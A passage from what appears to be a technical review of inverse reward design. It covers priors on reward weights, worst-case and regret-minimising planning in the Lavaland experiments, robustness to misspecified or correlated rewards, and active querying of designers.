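This happens because the prior is too narrow for the size of the rewards. If each weight has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1, the true weights have 46% of the peak density. The robot still expects lava to be worth 0.35 more than grass, but with a standard deviation of 8.2, so the true value is quite plausible.

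Rescaling the weights is equivalent to rescaling beta, so a designer has to choose the width of the prior and the value of beta together. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, notes a similar equivalence for observed choices.

### Comparing common priors

The table compares four priors on the lava weight when Alice's map has no lava. All four are centred on zero and have a standard deviation of 5. The prior with limited length is uniform over all sets of four weights whose length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most 12.2.

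| Prior | Within 1 of zero | Below −10 | Below −20 | Below −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a box | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited length | 14% | 1.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Laplace | 25% | 3.0% | 0.17% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The uniform prior is easy to state, and its limits are explicit. Ramachandran and Amir suggest it for people who know only the range of the rewards, and they prove that their sampling method converges quickly with it if the box is small enough. But a box needs a limit for every weight, and the box used here rules out a lava weight of −50.

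Limiting the length of the weight vector, or fixing it at 1, settles the overall size of the weights, which a proxy can't determine unless beta is known. However, one large weight then forces the others to be small. If Alice's weights of −1, −2, −50 and 10 are scaled to length 1, the weights on dirt and grass become −0.02 and −0.04. Beta would then have to be 51 times larger for her choice between dirt and grass to provide the same evidence.

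Ramachandran and Amir recommend normal or Laplace priors when most states have negligible rewards. A Laplace prior is often better than a normal one if a few features matter a lot and the rest hardly at all, because it gives more probability both to weights near zero and to very large ones. But it doesn't identify which of two duplicate features matters. For example, if two sensors in the same units always agree and their weights sum to 2, the prior gives the same density to every split in which both weights are between 0 and 2.

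Some methods use a prior without stating it. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when an expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), find implicit uniform or normal priors in several other algorithms.

Choi and Kim also tested how much a correct prior helps. They divided a 24 by 24 grid into regions, drew a weight for each region from a normal distribution, and gave the learner ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. The table shows results for the posterior mean. The weight error is the distance between the learned and true weights, and the value lost is how much worse the resulting policy is than the expert's.

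| Regions | Prior | Weight error | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| 36 | correct normal | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| 144 | uniform | 5.67 | 0.80 |
| 144 | correct normal | 1.36 | 0.54 |

The correct prior greatly reduced the weight error in both cases, but with 36 regions it led to a worse policy. The low weight errors may also be weak evidence of what the demonstrations revealed. Choi and Kim give 0.1 as the variance of the true weights, but the errors would make more sense if 0.1 were the standard deviation. In that case, guessing zero for every weight would already give errors of about 0.6 and 1.2.

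Restricting a normal prior to a fixed range can change it more than the designer intends. Choi and Kim consider a chain of five states in which the learner doesn't know the rewards of the two end states, 0.1 and 1. They centre normal priors with variance 1 on these true values and restrict both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The best policy for the posterior mean is wrong in one state, and they conclude that the most probable reward is a safer estimate than the mean. But cutting the priors off at 0 and 1 moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54. The two states therefore had nearly equal prior means, which probably explains part of the error. The cut-off doesn't move the most probable values, so using the most probable reward avoids this problem.

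### Sparsity and rank

A designer may know something about the structure of the reward without knowing the size of any weight. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers two such assumptions for rewards that change over time. Under the sparsity prior, the reward changes as rarely as possible. Under the rank prior, the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of the same few features, which the method has to discover. Each method looks for the simplest reward that explains the behaviour, rather than using a probability distribution as the prior.

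Shehab and colleagues tested the sparsity prior by simulating an agent whose reward changed five times in 50 steps on a five-by-five grid. The method found all five changes when given the agent's exact policy or 8 million recorded trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. The prior therefore has more influence when data are scarce, and the recovered reward is then too simple.

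Shehab and colleagues tested the rank prior on an agent whose true reward combined a preference for a home cell with one for a water cell, with weights that drifted over time. The method recovered the two features from the agent's exact policy. Many other pairs of features would have fitted equally well, so the researchers aligned the recovered pair with the true pair before comparing them. They then used the learned reward to plan in a grid with new walls, and measured how well the resulting policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. It scored −1.252, close to the −1.250 of the true reward's own policy. A standard method that knew the true features but assumed a constant reward scored −1.324.

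This is encouraging for Alice if her reward depends on just a few features. But an exact policy contains far more information than a single proxy, and a preference for few features gives the robot no reason to add a feature for lava, which it has never encountered.

### Several designers

If several people write proxies for the same robot, a single set of weights may fit none of them. If Alice dislikes grass and a colleague likes it, a robot that assumes one shared reward might conclude that grass doesn't matter. A mixture prior allows several sets of weights, and a Dirichlet process is a mixture prior that doesn't fix their number in advance. The prior probability that a new person joins an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and the prior probability that they start a new group is proportional to a number α, called the concentration. Each new group's weights come from a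 base prior.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) used this prior to sort demonstrations by simulated experts in a ten-by-ten grid of coloured objects. The base prior was standard normal. With ten demonstrations from each of two types of expert, the method sorted all 20 correctly. With three types, it found the right number of groups but assigned many demonstrations to the wrong group. Its scores on two grids were 0.58 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

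The base prior and α don't seem to have caused those mistakes, since other values of α gave no better results. One expert was supposed to seek blue objects and avoid red ones, but the first grid had no blue objects, so this expert only avoided red. The second grid had all the relevant colours, but the experts' paths still overlapped too much.

A method can also sort the experts correctly without recovering their weights. For the two types, Katupilla and Lakshminath report an average distance of 1.355 between the true and recovered weights after scaling both to length 1. Two vectors of length 1 at that distance are 85 degrees apart, so they are almost unrelated. Katupilla and Lakshminath write that the method accurately recovered the weights on the relevant colours, which is hard to reconcile with this distance.

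The choice of α deserves the same scrutiny as the width of a normal prior. The main experiments set α to 5, which gives an expected 8.5 groups among 20 demonstrations before any evidence. There were only two types, but in shorter runs the method found three groups for values of α from 1 to 5 and four for values of 7 and 10. The longer run with α at 5 found both types.

### Checking a prior before using it

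A designer can test a prior by working out what it implies for situations she understands:

1. Put the features into comparable units. One option is to make one unit the largest amount of the feature that she expects on a single trip.
2. Fix the overall scale, for example by setting dirt to −1, and then choose beta and the width of the prior on that scale.
3. Draw a thousand rewards from the prior and list what they give to each situation she can name, including ones that never occur in training. If dirt is worth −1 and lava has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, lava is better than dirt in 58% of the draws. Alice might prefer a prior with a lower mean for unfamiliar terrain.
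4. Compare the draws with the reason for choosing the prior. Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta prior for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards. The formula they print is symmetric, however, so on a grid of 100 cells about half would have rewards in the upper half of the range, and about 20 would be within 10% of the maximum.
5. Plan with some of the draws in the training environment and count the resulting behaviours. On the three-route map, this would reveal that the uniform prior gives Alice's preferred route only an 8% chance.
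6. Repeat the inference under a second prior that she also considers reasonable. On the two-route map, raising the prior probability of grass at −3 from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the posterior from 0.47 to 0.93, so a single proxy isn't enough to settle the grass weight. After the same choice on ten maps with independent errors, both posteriors exceed 0.9999. The probability of lava at −10 stays at whatever each prior gave it.
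7. Widen the limits and run the inference again if the posterior piles up against one of them.

Agreement between the posteriors from two priors is reassuring only if at least one prior includes the true reward or something close to it. Otherwise, both posteriors can concentrate on the same wrong reward.

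## Planning with the inferred rewards: the Lavaland experiments

A posterior gives the robot many plausible rewards, but it can drive only one route. The simplest rule is to choose the route with the highest expected reward under the posterior. For linear rewards,

E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

so this rule leads to the same route as planning with the mean weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject it for that reason, since the robot would work out how uncertain each weight is and then make no use of the result.

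For example, suppose the posterior puts dirt at exactly −1 and lava at either −10 or +8, with equal probability. The mean lava weight is −1, so the robot treats lava like dirt. On Alice's lava map, excluding the target, the expected reward is −6 for the six-step dirt route and −4 for the shortcut, which has one dirt cell and three lava cells. The robot takes the shortcut, just as it would if it were certain that lava was no worse than dirt.

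Whether this is a mistake depends on the prior, which determines the mean weight for lava. A robot with a mean of −20 would avoid lava under the same rule, but one whose prior is centred on zero treats unfamiliar terrain as harmless on average. If the robot can learn more about the reward before it acts, for example by asking Alice, the rule no longer reduces to planning with the mean weights.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

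Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot cautious instead. It draws weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and judges each trajectory by the sample that gives it the lowest reward. It then chooses the trajectory ξ that maximises

min_i w_i · φ(ξ)

If the reward for lava could be either −10 or +8, the worst-case reward is −31 for the shortcut and −6 for the dirt route, so the robot stays on the dirt.

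A second version looks for the worst sample separately at each step t, where the robot is in state s_t. The robot then maximises

Σ_t min_i w_i · φ(s_t)

The second version is more pessimistic because it can use a different sample at each step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of water, and the robot has two reward samples. One gives lava −10 and water +8, and the other gives lava +8 and water −10. The route earns −2 under either sample, so the first version prefers it to a detour of six dirt cells. The second version uses the lowest value for each cell, so it scores the route at −20 and takes the detour.

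Before their main experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several planners and found that the choice of planner made the biggest difference. Planning for the worst case at each step was substantially more robust than planning for the worst case over a whole trajectory. They suspect this is because the number of samples was limited. To be cautious about every terrain at once, the per-trajectory version needs a single sample in which all of them are bad. If there are ten unfamiliar terrains and each is independently bad in half the samples, 50 samples have only a 5% chance of including such a sample. The per-step version only needs each terrain to be bad in at least one sample, which is practically certain.

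The extra caution can also be unjustified. If the evidence had shown that the weights for lava and water add up to −2, no plausible reward would give that route −20.

In both versions, the robot's caution also depends on how many samples it draws. If the posterior for the lava weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the lowest of 10 samples is about −7.7 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is about −16.2. Even with 1,000 samples, the robot would usually cross one cell of lava rather than take a detour of twenty dirt cells, although the detour would be the better choice if the true lava weight were −50.

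### The choice of zero point

The result of worst-case planning depends on where each feature's zero lies, a weakness that neither the inference nor expected-reward planning shares. Suppose there is one feature, with a weight of either 2 or −1, and its value is 3 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. The second row of the table shows the same choice after subtracting 3 from both feature values.

| Feature values | Worst case for action 1 | Worst case for action 2 | Choice |
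|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | −3 | −2 | action 2 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | −2 | action 1 |

In both rows, action 1 is better by 2 if the weight is 2, and action 2 is better by 1 if the weight is −1. But after the subtraction, action 1's feature value is zero, so its reward is zero under both weights. The robot then prefers it to any action whose reward could be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot will choose whichever of two actions has its features set to zero, unless every sampled weight favours the other.

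Their remedy is to choose the zero point deliberately. For each sample w_i, the planner subtracts a reference reward c_i from the trajectory's reward, and only then looks for the worst case. They tried three references:

- **The starting state.** Its features become zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about the reward of going elsewhere.
- **The feature counts from training.** An unsure robot tries to match the behaviour that the proxy produced in training.
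- **The other trajectories on the map.** Here c_i is log Σ_ξ exp(w_i · φ(ξ)), the logarithm of the constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

The training feature counts worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their training and test maps being similar, so the robot could usually find a route like those from training despite the new terrain. They expect the right reference to depend on the situation.

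Alice's lava map suggests another reason. The table compares the two routes with lava at −10 or +8. The starting state is a dirt cell, and the training behaviour is her six-step dirt route.

| Rule | Dirt route | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −6 | −4 | shortcut |
| Worst case, no reference | −6 | −31 | dirt |
| Worst case, starting state | 0 | −27 | dirt |
| Worst case, training feature counts | 0 | −25 | dirt |
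| Worst case, other trajectories | −29 | −25 | shortcut |

The training route contains no lava, so its reward is the same under both samples, and subtracting it leaves the uncertainty about lava unchanged. The last reference includes the shortcut. If lava is worth +8, the shortcut earns 23 and the dirt route earns 29 less. If lava is worth −10, the shortcut earns only 25 less than the dirt route. The planner counts a missed gain as a loss, so it sends the robot across the lava.

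### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a grid world in which the robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated the maps at random, favouring layouts in which neighbouring cells have the same terrain. Excluding targets, the training environment was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test environment was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The ratio of dirt to grass was therefore the same in both.

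The experiments measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched at least one lava cell. As a rough comparison, if lava cells were scattered independently, a ten-cell route chosen without regard to terrain would touch lava 40% of the time. The baseline was a literal robot, which planned with the proxy exactly as written. The other robots ran inverse reward design and then planned for the worst case. They approximated the normalizing constant with either sampled proxies or imagined demonstrations.

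The experiments had four versions, which differed in what the reward function received:

| Input to the proxy | Proxy | Result with inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator per terrain, including lava | random weights | avoided lava |
| Terrain readings from two sensors | random weights | went to the deceptive cells less often than the literal robot |
| 50 raw observation values | linear regression on 1,000 example cells | avoided lava, much as with indicators |
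| Labels from a terrain classifier | +1 target, +0.1 dirt, −0.2 grass | did worse than with raw observations |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show these results in a bar chart and give no percentages in the text. A referee for NIPS (2017) asked them to add units to the vertical axis of the submitted version and to explain the error bars. Another called the environments toy problems that were suitable as a proof of concept, and wanted to see a real task with a reward written by a person.

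With indicators, every lava weight fits the training behaviour equally well, so the samples include some that heavily penalise lava. Similarly, in the earlier two-sensor example, lava could be worth −2, 4 or 10, depending on how the weights are split between the sensors, but a real target is worth 10 under every split. The cautious robot therefore goes to the real target, whereas a literal robot might go to the lava if the lava is closer.

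In the other two versions, the robot has no lava feature. It instead observes 50 values drawn from a normal distribution specific to each terrain. For the raw-observation proxy, the researchers sampled 1,000 cells of dirt, grass and target and fitted a linear reward to the values +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and +1 for target. The fit also assigns lava an arbitrary reward.

This version succeeded even though it resembles the colour encoding that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about. One difference is that it has 50 values instead of three. Many sets of weights therefore give the familiar terrains roughly the right rewards but differ in the reward they give lava, and the planner can respond to that difference.

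### Why classifier outputs were hardest

In the classifier version, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then assigns the proxy weights to those labels. There is no label for lava, so the classifier gives lava cells one of these three.

This makes the literal robot's task harder because the classifier labels each lava cell separately, and mistaking just one for the target is enough to attract the robot. If each lava cell independently had a one-in-three chance of being mistaken for the target, a map with five lava cells would contain at least one false target 87% of the time.

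Inverse reward design also did worse. It used behaviours that came from planning with labels, but the rewards it inferred were linear in the raw observations. Because the classifier is non-linear, there may be no linear reward that reproduces the proxy's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the inference had to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour well and also work out how uncertain that reward was. Finding a good match is much easier when the proxy is itself linear in the raw observations.

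Inferring rewards on the labels instead would have made the proxy easier to match, but the robot could not have distinguished a lava cell labelled as a target from a real target.

### Avoiding lava without recovering its weight

The robot avoided lava because lava's weight was unknown. If the unfamiliar cells had been gold, the robot would have had the same training map, proxy and posterior, so it would have taken the same route. With a true weight of +8 for those cells, the shortcut on Alice's map gives a reward of 23 and the dirt route gives −6, so the cautious robot gets 29 less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, writing that a risk-averse robot also avoids potentially good things, "like a giant pot of gold".

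Avoiding unfamiliar things may be worth the missed rewards. Driving into lava can destroy the robot, while a missed pot of gold will usually still be there after someone has inspected it. But this argument depends on a judgement about what unfamiliar things are likely to be, and the proxy provides no evidence for that judgement. A designer who thinks new terrain is usually dangerous could also put that belief into the prior, so that the robot could weigh the danger against the length of a detour.

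The experiments also don't test whether the robot recovered the weights for familiar terrain. In the two versions with indicators or sensors, the researchers drew the proxy at random rather than simulating a designer trying to express a true reward. They measured only contact with lava, so a robot that stood still on dirt would get a perfect score without reaching the target. Measuring regret would have shown how much reward the robot gave up to stay safe.

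The small share of lava also helped, because the robot can usually go around unfamiliar cells when they make up only 5% of the map. If most of the map were unfamiliar, every route might have a terrible worst case, and the planner's choice would depend heavily on the samples and the reference point.

### Minimising the worst regret

Later work on robust planning looks for behaviour that performs well under every reward in a plausible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose minimising the largest loss under any reward in the set. They use the worst case because they assume only that the true reward is in the set and have no probabilities for its members. For planning, the loss is regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

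Using regret removes the zero-point problem because a constant added to every option cancels. In the two-action example, action 1 has a regret of 1 if the weight is −1, and action 2 has a regret of 2 if the weight is 2. The robot therefore chooses action 1 with or without the subtraction.

But minimising regret reliably keeps the robot out of lava only if the set contains no reward for crossing it that is comparable in size to the penalty. On Alice's map, with lava at −10 or +8, the largest regret is 29 for the dirt route and 25 for the shortcut, so a robot that must commit to one route takes the shortcut. If it can choose at random, it minimises its largest expected regret by taking the shortcut 54% of the time. The third reference point above gives the same numbers, because the logarithm of the constant is close to the highest available reward when one route is much better than the rest.

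Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the simpler task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences that the plausible rewards allow and returns the midpoint. In their example, a simulated person has preferences over three kinds of objects on a road, and the algorithm receives six pieces of feedback about them. The true difference between the two policies is 0.39. The plausible rewards allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns 0.20 and guarantees an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary plausible reward could have led to an error of 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback isn't enough to determine which policy the person prefers, and this uncertainty wouldn't be visible from a single recovered reward.

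### Training against correlated rewards

Liu and colleagues apply worst-case planning to larger problems, using the set of all rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy. They scale the rewards so that the reference policy averages zero. This policy then serves as the reference point, much as the training feature counts do in Lavaland. The correlation also ties the rewards of different states together, so an adversary choosing the worst reward in this set can't make every state as bad as possible at once, as it could with the per-step planner.

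For a policy that stays within the states and actions visited by the reference policy, Liu and colleagues derive the worst case as

r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the states and actions they visit. For example, if m is 1 and χ² is 2, the worst case is 0.46 when r is 0.9 and −0.52 when r is 0.4. So the same policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy if the proxy correlates strongly with the true reward, but could do worse than the reference policy if the correlation is weak.

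Their method, Max-Min, trains a policy to maximise this worst case. They compare it with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy while penalising departures from the reference policy. The table gives the average rewards, on a scale where the reference policy scores zero. The worst cases leave out trajectories with states the reference policy never visited or actions it never took.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
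|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose monitoring | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model training | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min has the better worst case in every row, as expected, because it was trained to maximise the worst case. The true reward is a more independent test, and by that measure ORPO did better in three of the five environments. This comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because its developers chose its settings using the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO did worse than the reference policy by the true reward, while Max-Min did better than it.

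The result also depends on choosing r well. In the traffic simulation, Liu and colleagues evaluated policies against the worst reward with a correlation of 0.3. A policy trained with r = 0.3 scored −268, while one trained with r = 0.9 scored about −95,000. They suggest starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown.

All the worst cases in the table are negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the reference policy. The linear version of Max-Min appears to do better, with worst cases of +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic, but these cover only rewards that are weighted sums of the proxy's features with no negative weights.

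But in both simulations the true reward uses a feature that the proxy lacks. The traffic proxy uses speed instead of commuting time, and the pandemic proxy omits political cost. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst case using the true reward's features, it fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic. The policies still did well under the true reward, scoring 16.46 and 3.65, but the guarantee of improvement had depended on leaving out the missing features.

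## When no reward in the hypothesis space matches the true one

Liu and colleagues' guarantee did not hold in the traffic and pandemic simulations because the true reward used features that the proxy lacked. A hypothesis space of linear rewards can also exclude the true reward when it has all the right features, because it contains only weighted sums of them.

Suppose Alice has a cleaning robot that can use bleach or an ammonia-based cleaner. Either product cleans a room, but together they give off toxic gas. The robot has one yes-or-no feature for each product. The numbers below are made up. The last two columns show the linear rewards that best fit two different sets of training cases.

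| Products used | True reward | Fit if training never shows both | Fit if training shows all four equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Bleach | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ammonia | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both | −1 | 2 | −0.25 |

If training never shows both products together, weights of 1 and 1 fit perfectly and predict a reward of 2 for using both, which gasses the house. If training shows all four cases equally often, the least-squares fit has a constant of 0.75 and a weight of −0.5 on each product, so the robot uses neither and leaves every room dirty. If the other three cases are equally common, the fit ranks using both products first when that case makes up less than 10% of the training cases, and using neither first when it makes up more.

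Under the true reward, each single product scores higher than either "neither" or "both". More data can't help a linear reward reproduce this, because any linear reward gives the two single products the same combined score as "neither" and "both".

A linear reward can still produce good behaviour in some rooms. With a weight of 1 on bleach and −2 on ammonia, the robot uses only bleach, and no other behaviour would be better. It does worse than it could only when ammonia is the sole product available, because it then does nothing. Inverse reward design compares behaviours rather than fitting reward values to individual cases, so it could in principle settle on such a reward, but whether it does depends on the evidence.

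### Where the posterior ends up

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no hypothesis is correct, the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses as evidence grows, under certain conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true source of the data. This divergence is the average, over data from the true source, of the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under the source to its probability under the hypothesis. The posterior therefore concentrates near the hypothesis that best predicts the training evidence, which need not be the one that leads to the best behaviour.

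Suppose Alice writes a separate proxy for each of many rooms. Each room offers one alternative to doing nothing, which is to use bleach, ammonia or both. The robot knows that her errors are independent and that her accuracy beta is 1. Rooms with only bleach are as common as rooms with only ammonia. The table shows how the weights on which the posterior concentrates depend on the number of rooms that offer both products.

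| Share of rooms offering both | Weight on each product | Predicted reward for both | Robot's choice if it can do anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | both |
| 10% | 0.52 | 1.04 | both |
| 33% | 0 | 0 | no preference |
| 60% | −0.27 | −0.54 | neither |

Alice's true reward is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the mix of training rooms. In the third row, the robot becomes increasingly certain that she doesn't care what it does, so it expects her to choose at random. She actually picks the better option 73% of the time, but every other linear reward predicts her choices even less well.

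Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from one distribution, that the prior give enough probability to hypotheses close to the best one, and that the hypothesis space not be too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that it isn't enough for the prior to include hypotheses arbitrarily close to the best one.

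There may also be several best hypotheses. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles on any fixed distribution over them. To see how this can happen, suppose Alice likes two routes equally and picks each half the time, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, that she picks the first route 60% of the time or that she picks the second 60% of the time. Each choice multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favor of the hypothesis that she prefers the route she just picked. After 10,000 choices, one route could easily be ahead by 100, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The robot would then be almost certain of one hypothesis, and later choices could make it equally certain of the other.

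Some kinds of misspecification do no harm in the limit. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the correct regression curve if the prior allows for that curve. But in the cleaning example, the hypothesis space leaves out what the robot needs to learn.

### A linear model that gets worse with more data

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found an exception to the usual pattern. In their simplest experiment, a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it draws x uniformly between −1 and 1 and sets y to normal noise with mean zero. On tails, it sets both x and y to zero. The best prediction of y is therefore zero for every x.

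The learner fits polynomials in x, which are linear in the features x, x², x³ and so on. The correct curve is a constant, the simplest model in the hypothesis space, and the prior gives it substantial probability. The learner's only mistake is to assume that all the data are equally noisy, when half the points have no noise. Yet as the learner sees more data, its posterior moves to polynomials of increasingly high degree, and its predictions are poor.

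The noiseless points can mislead Bayesian inference even though they lie exactly on the correct curve, because a mixture of many complicated curves can assign the data higher probability than any single curve in the hypothesis space. The posterior then stays spread over those curves, although each one is far from the truth. When Grünwald and van Ommen used one large model instead of a choice between models of different sizes, the posterior eventually concentrated on the best hypothesis, but this took far more data than with a correct noise model.

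Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η before multiplying it by the prior:

P(w | data) ∝ P(data | w)^η × P(w)

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, while setting it to 0 ignores the data. The method sets η by checking how well the posterior predicts each new data point in turn. With 100 data points in one version of the experiment, this gave an η of about 0.4 and very good predictions. In inverse reward design, beta already plays the role of η in the imagined-demonstrations shortcut, but not in the exact calculation.

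Grünwald and van Ommen write that whether this failure occurs with real data needs further study. A comparable designer would make no mistakes on easy maps and many on hard ones, while the robot assumed the same beta for all maps. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments used regression rather than proxies, so they don't show that such a designer would mislead the robot in the same way.

### One proxy is not a large sample

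These results describe what happens as the evidence grows without limit, but inverse reward design usually starts from a single proxy. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about the cleaning products, weights of 0 and 0 or weights of 1 and 1, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If Alice writes one proxy that makes the robot use bleach instead of doing nothing, the probability of weights 1 and 1 rises to 0.59. With equal numbers of the three kinds of room, the average proxy favours weights 0 and 0 by a factor of only about 1.25. After 100 proxies, the odds in favour of weights 0 and 0 would typically be nearly 6 billion to 1.

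After one proxy, the prior therefore still has a large influence, and the robot's uncertainty may be useful. But a misspecified hypothesis space can already make the robot certain of something false. Whatever proxy Alice writes, the robot believes with probability 1 that the reward for both products together is the sum of the rewards for each.

### When a nearly linear reward is good enough

Liu and colleagues defend the linear assumption by arguing that weighted sums of interpretable features are a natural way to approximate the reward in many real tasks. They add that the assumption keeps unrealistic rewards out of worst-case planning. An approximation can be enough if it holds everywhere the robot might go.

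Suppose some linear reward is within e of the true reward at every step, and each trip lasts H steps. Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π and L(π) for its expected linear reward. The two totals can differ by at most eH. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the linear one. Then

J(π*) ≤ L(π*) + eH ≤ L(π̂) + eH ≤ J(π̂) + 2eH

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest linear reward. Optimising the linear reward therefore loses at most 2eH of true reward. With an error of at most 0.1 per step over 20 steps, the loss is at most 4. If the planner falls short of the best linear reward, the shortfall adds to the maximum loss.

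The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose one 20-step route has a true reward of 0.1 per step and another has −0.1, but the linear reward gives both zero. The robot then has no reason to prefer either route, and if it takes the second, it earns exactly 4 less true reward than it would have on the first.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) have a similar result for learning from demonstrations. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus an error, their algorithm does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest error. The reason is slightly different from before: their algorithm matches the expert's feature counts, so the linear part of the reward is almost the same for both, whatever the weights are. The rest of the gap comes from the error, which can add to it at most once for the algorithm's policy and once for the expert's. This argument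 doesn't cover a robot that plans with inferred weights in a new environment, where the bound of 2eH applies only if those weights give a reward close to the true one.

The bound also fails if the error is small only in training. In the cleaning example, weights of 1 and 1 have zero error as long as nobody combines the products. In a new building with 20 rooms where the robot can use both, it does so in every room and earns −20, while the best policy earns 20. The loss is 40, but the bound calculated from the training error is zero. Since the linear reward for using both products is too high by 3, the correct bound in the new building is 2 × 3 × 20 = 120.

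A small average error isn't enough either. For example, a linear reward could be exactly right on 99 cells of a 100-cell map, where the true reward is zero, but predict +1 on the last cell, where the true reward is −9. The average error is 0.1, but a robot that starts on the last cell stays there for all 20 steps and earns −180 instead of 0. A planner maximizes predicted reward, so it tends to find the places where the prediction is too high.

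### Asking about worse options

*Active Inverse Reward Design* tests what happens when a robot assumes linear rewards but the true reward isn't linear. The method breaks reward design into a series of questions. In each question, the designer chooses the best proxy from a small set, and the robot updates its posterior before choosing the next set.

The motivating example is an assistant that books flights for Alice. She likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). She first gives price a weight of −1, and the assistant picks a $6 flight when she would have preferred a nonstop flight for $7. She adds a weight of −5 for stops, and it picks the $7 flight. She thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about red-eyes, and the next time the assistant books a cheap one that she doesn't want.

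Her final proxy shows only that the $7 flight was the best one available. To learn about red-eyes, the assistant offers her two proxies that both give stops a weight of zero, one leading to a $6 red-eye and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she prefers the second, which shows that avoiding the red-eye is worth more than $2 to her.

The robot picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

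H[answer] − E(H[answer | true reward])

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what Alice will answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain on average if it knew her true reward. Without the second term, the robot might ask about two options that she finds equally good, because it couldn't predict her choice, even though it would learn nothing from her choice. On the earlier two-route map, where grass is worth −1 or −3 with equal probability, asking Alice to choose between the routes has an expected gain of 0.41 bits.

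There are two kinds of query. A discrete query lists a few complete proxies. A pool of 100 proxies has about 75 million possible sets of five, so the method builds the set by repeatedly adding the most informative proxy. This worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. A feature query fixes most of the weights, and the designer tunes the remaining one, two or three. The method chooses which weights to leave free and what values to give the others, and both choices improved the results.

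The simulations used two domains:

- **Flight shopping.** The agent picks one of 100 flights. Each flight has 20 features drawn from a normal distribution.
- **Chilly World.** The agent walks for 20 steps through a ten-by-ten grid with random walls and 20 objects. Its features measure how close it is to each object. It should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones.

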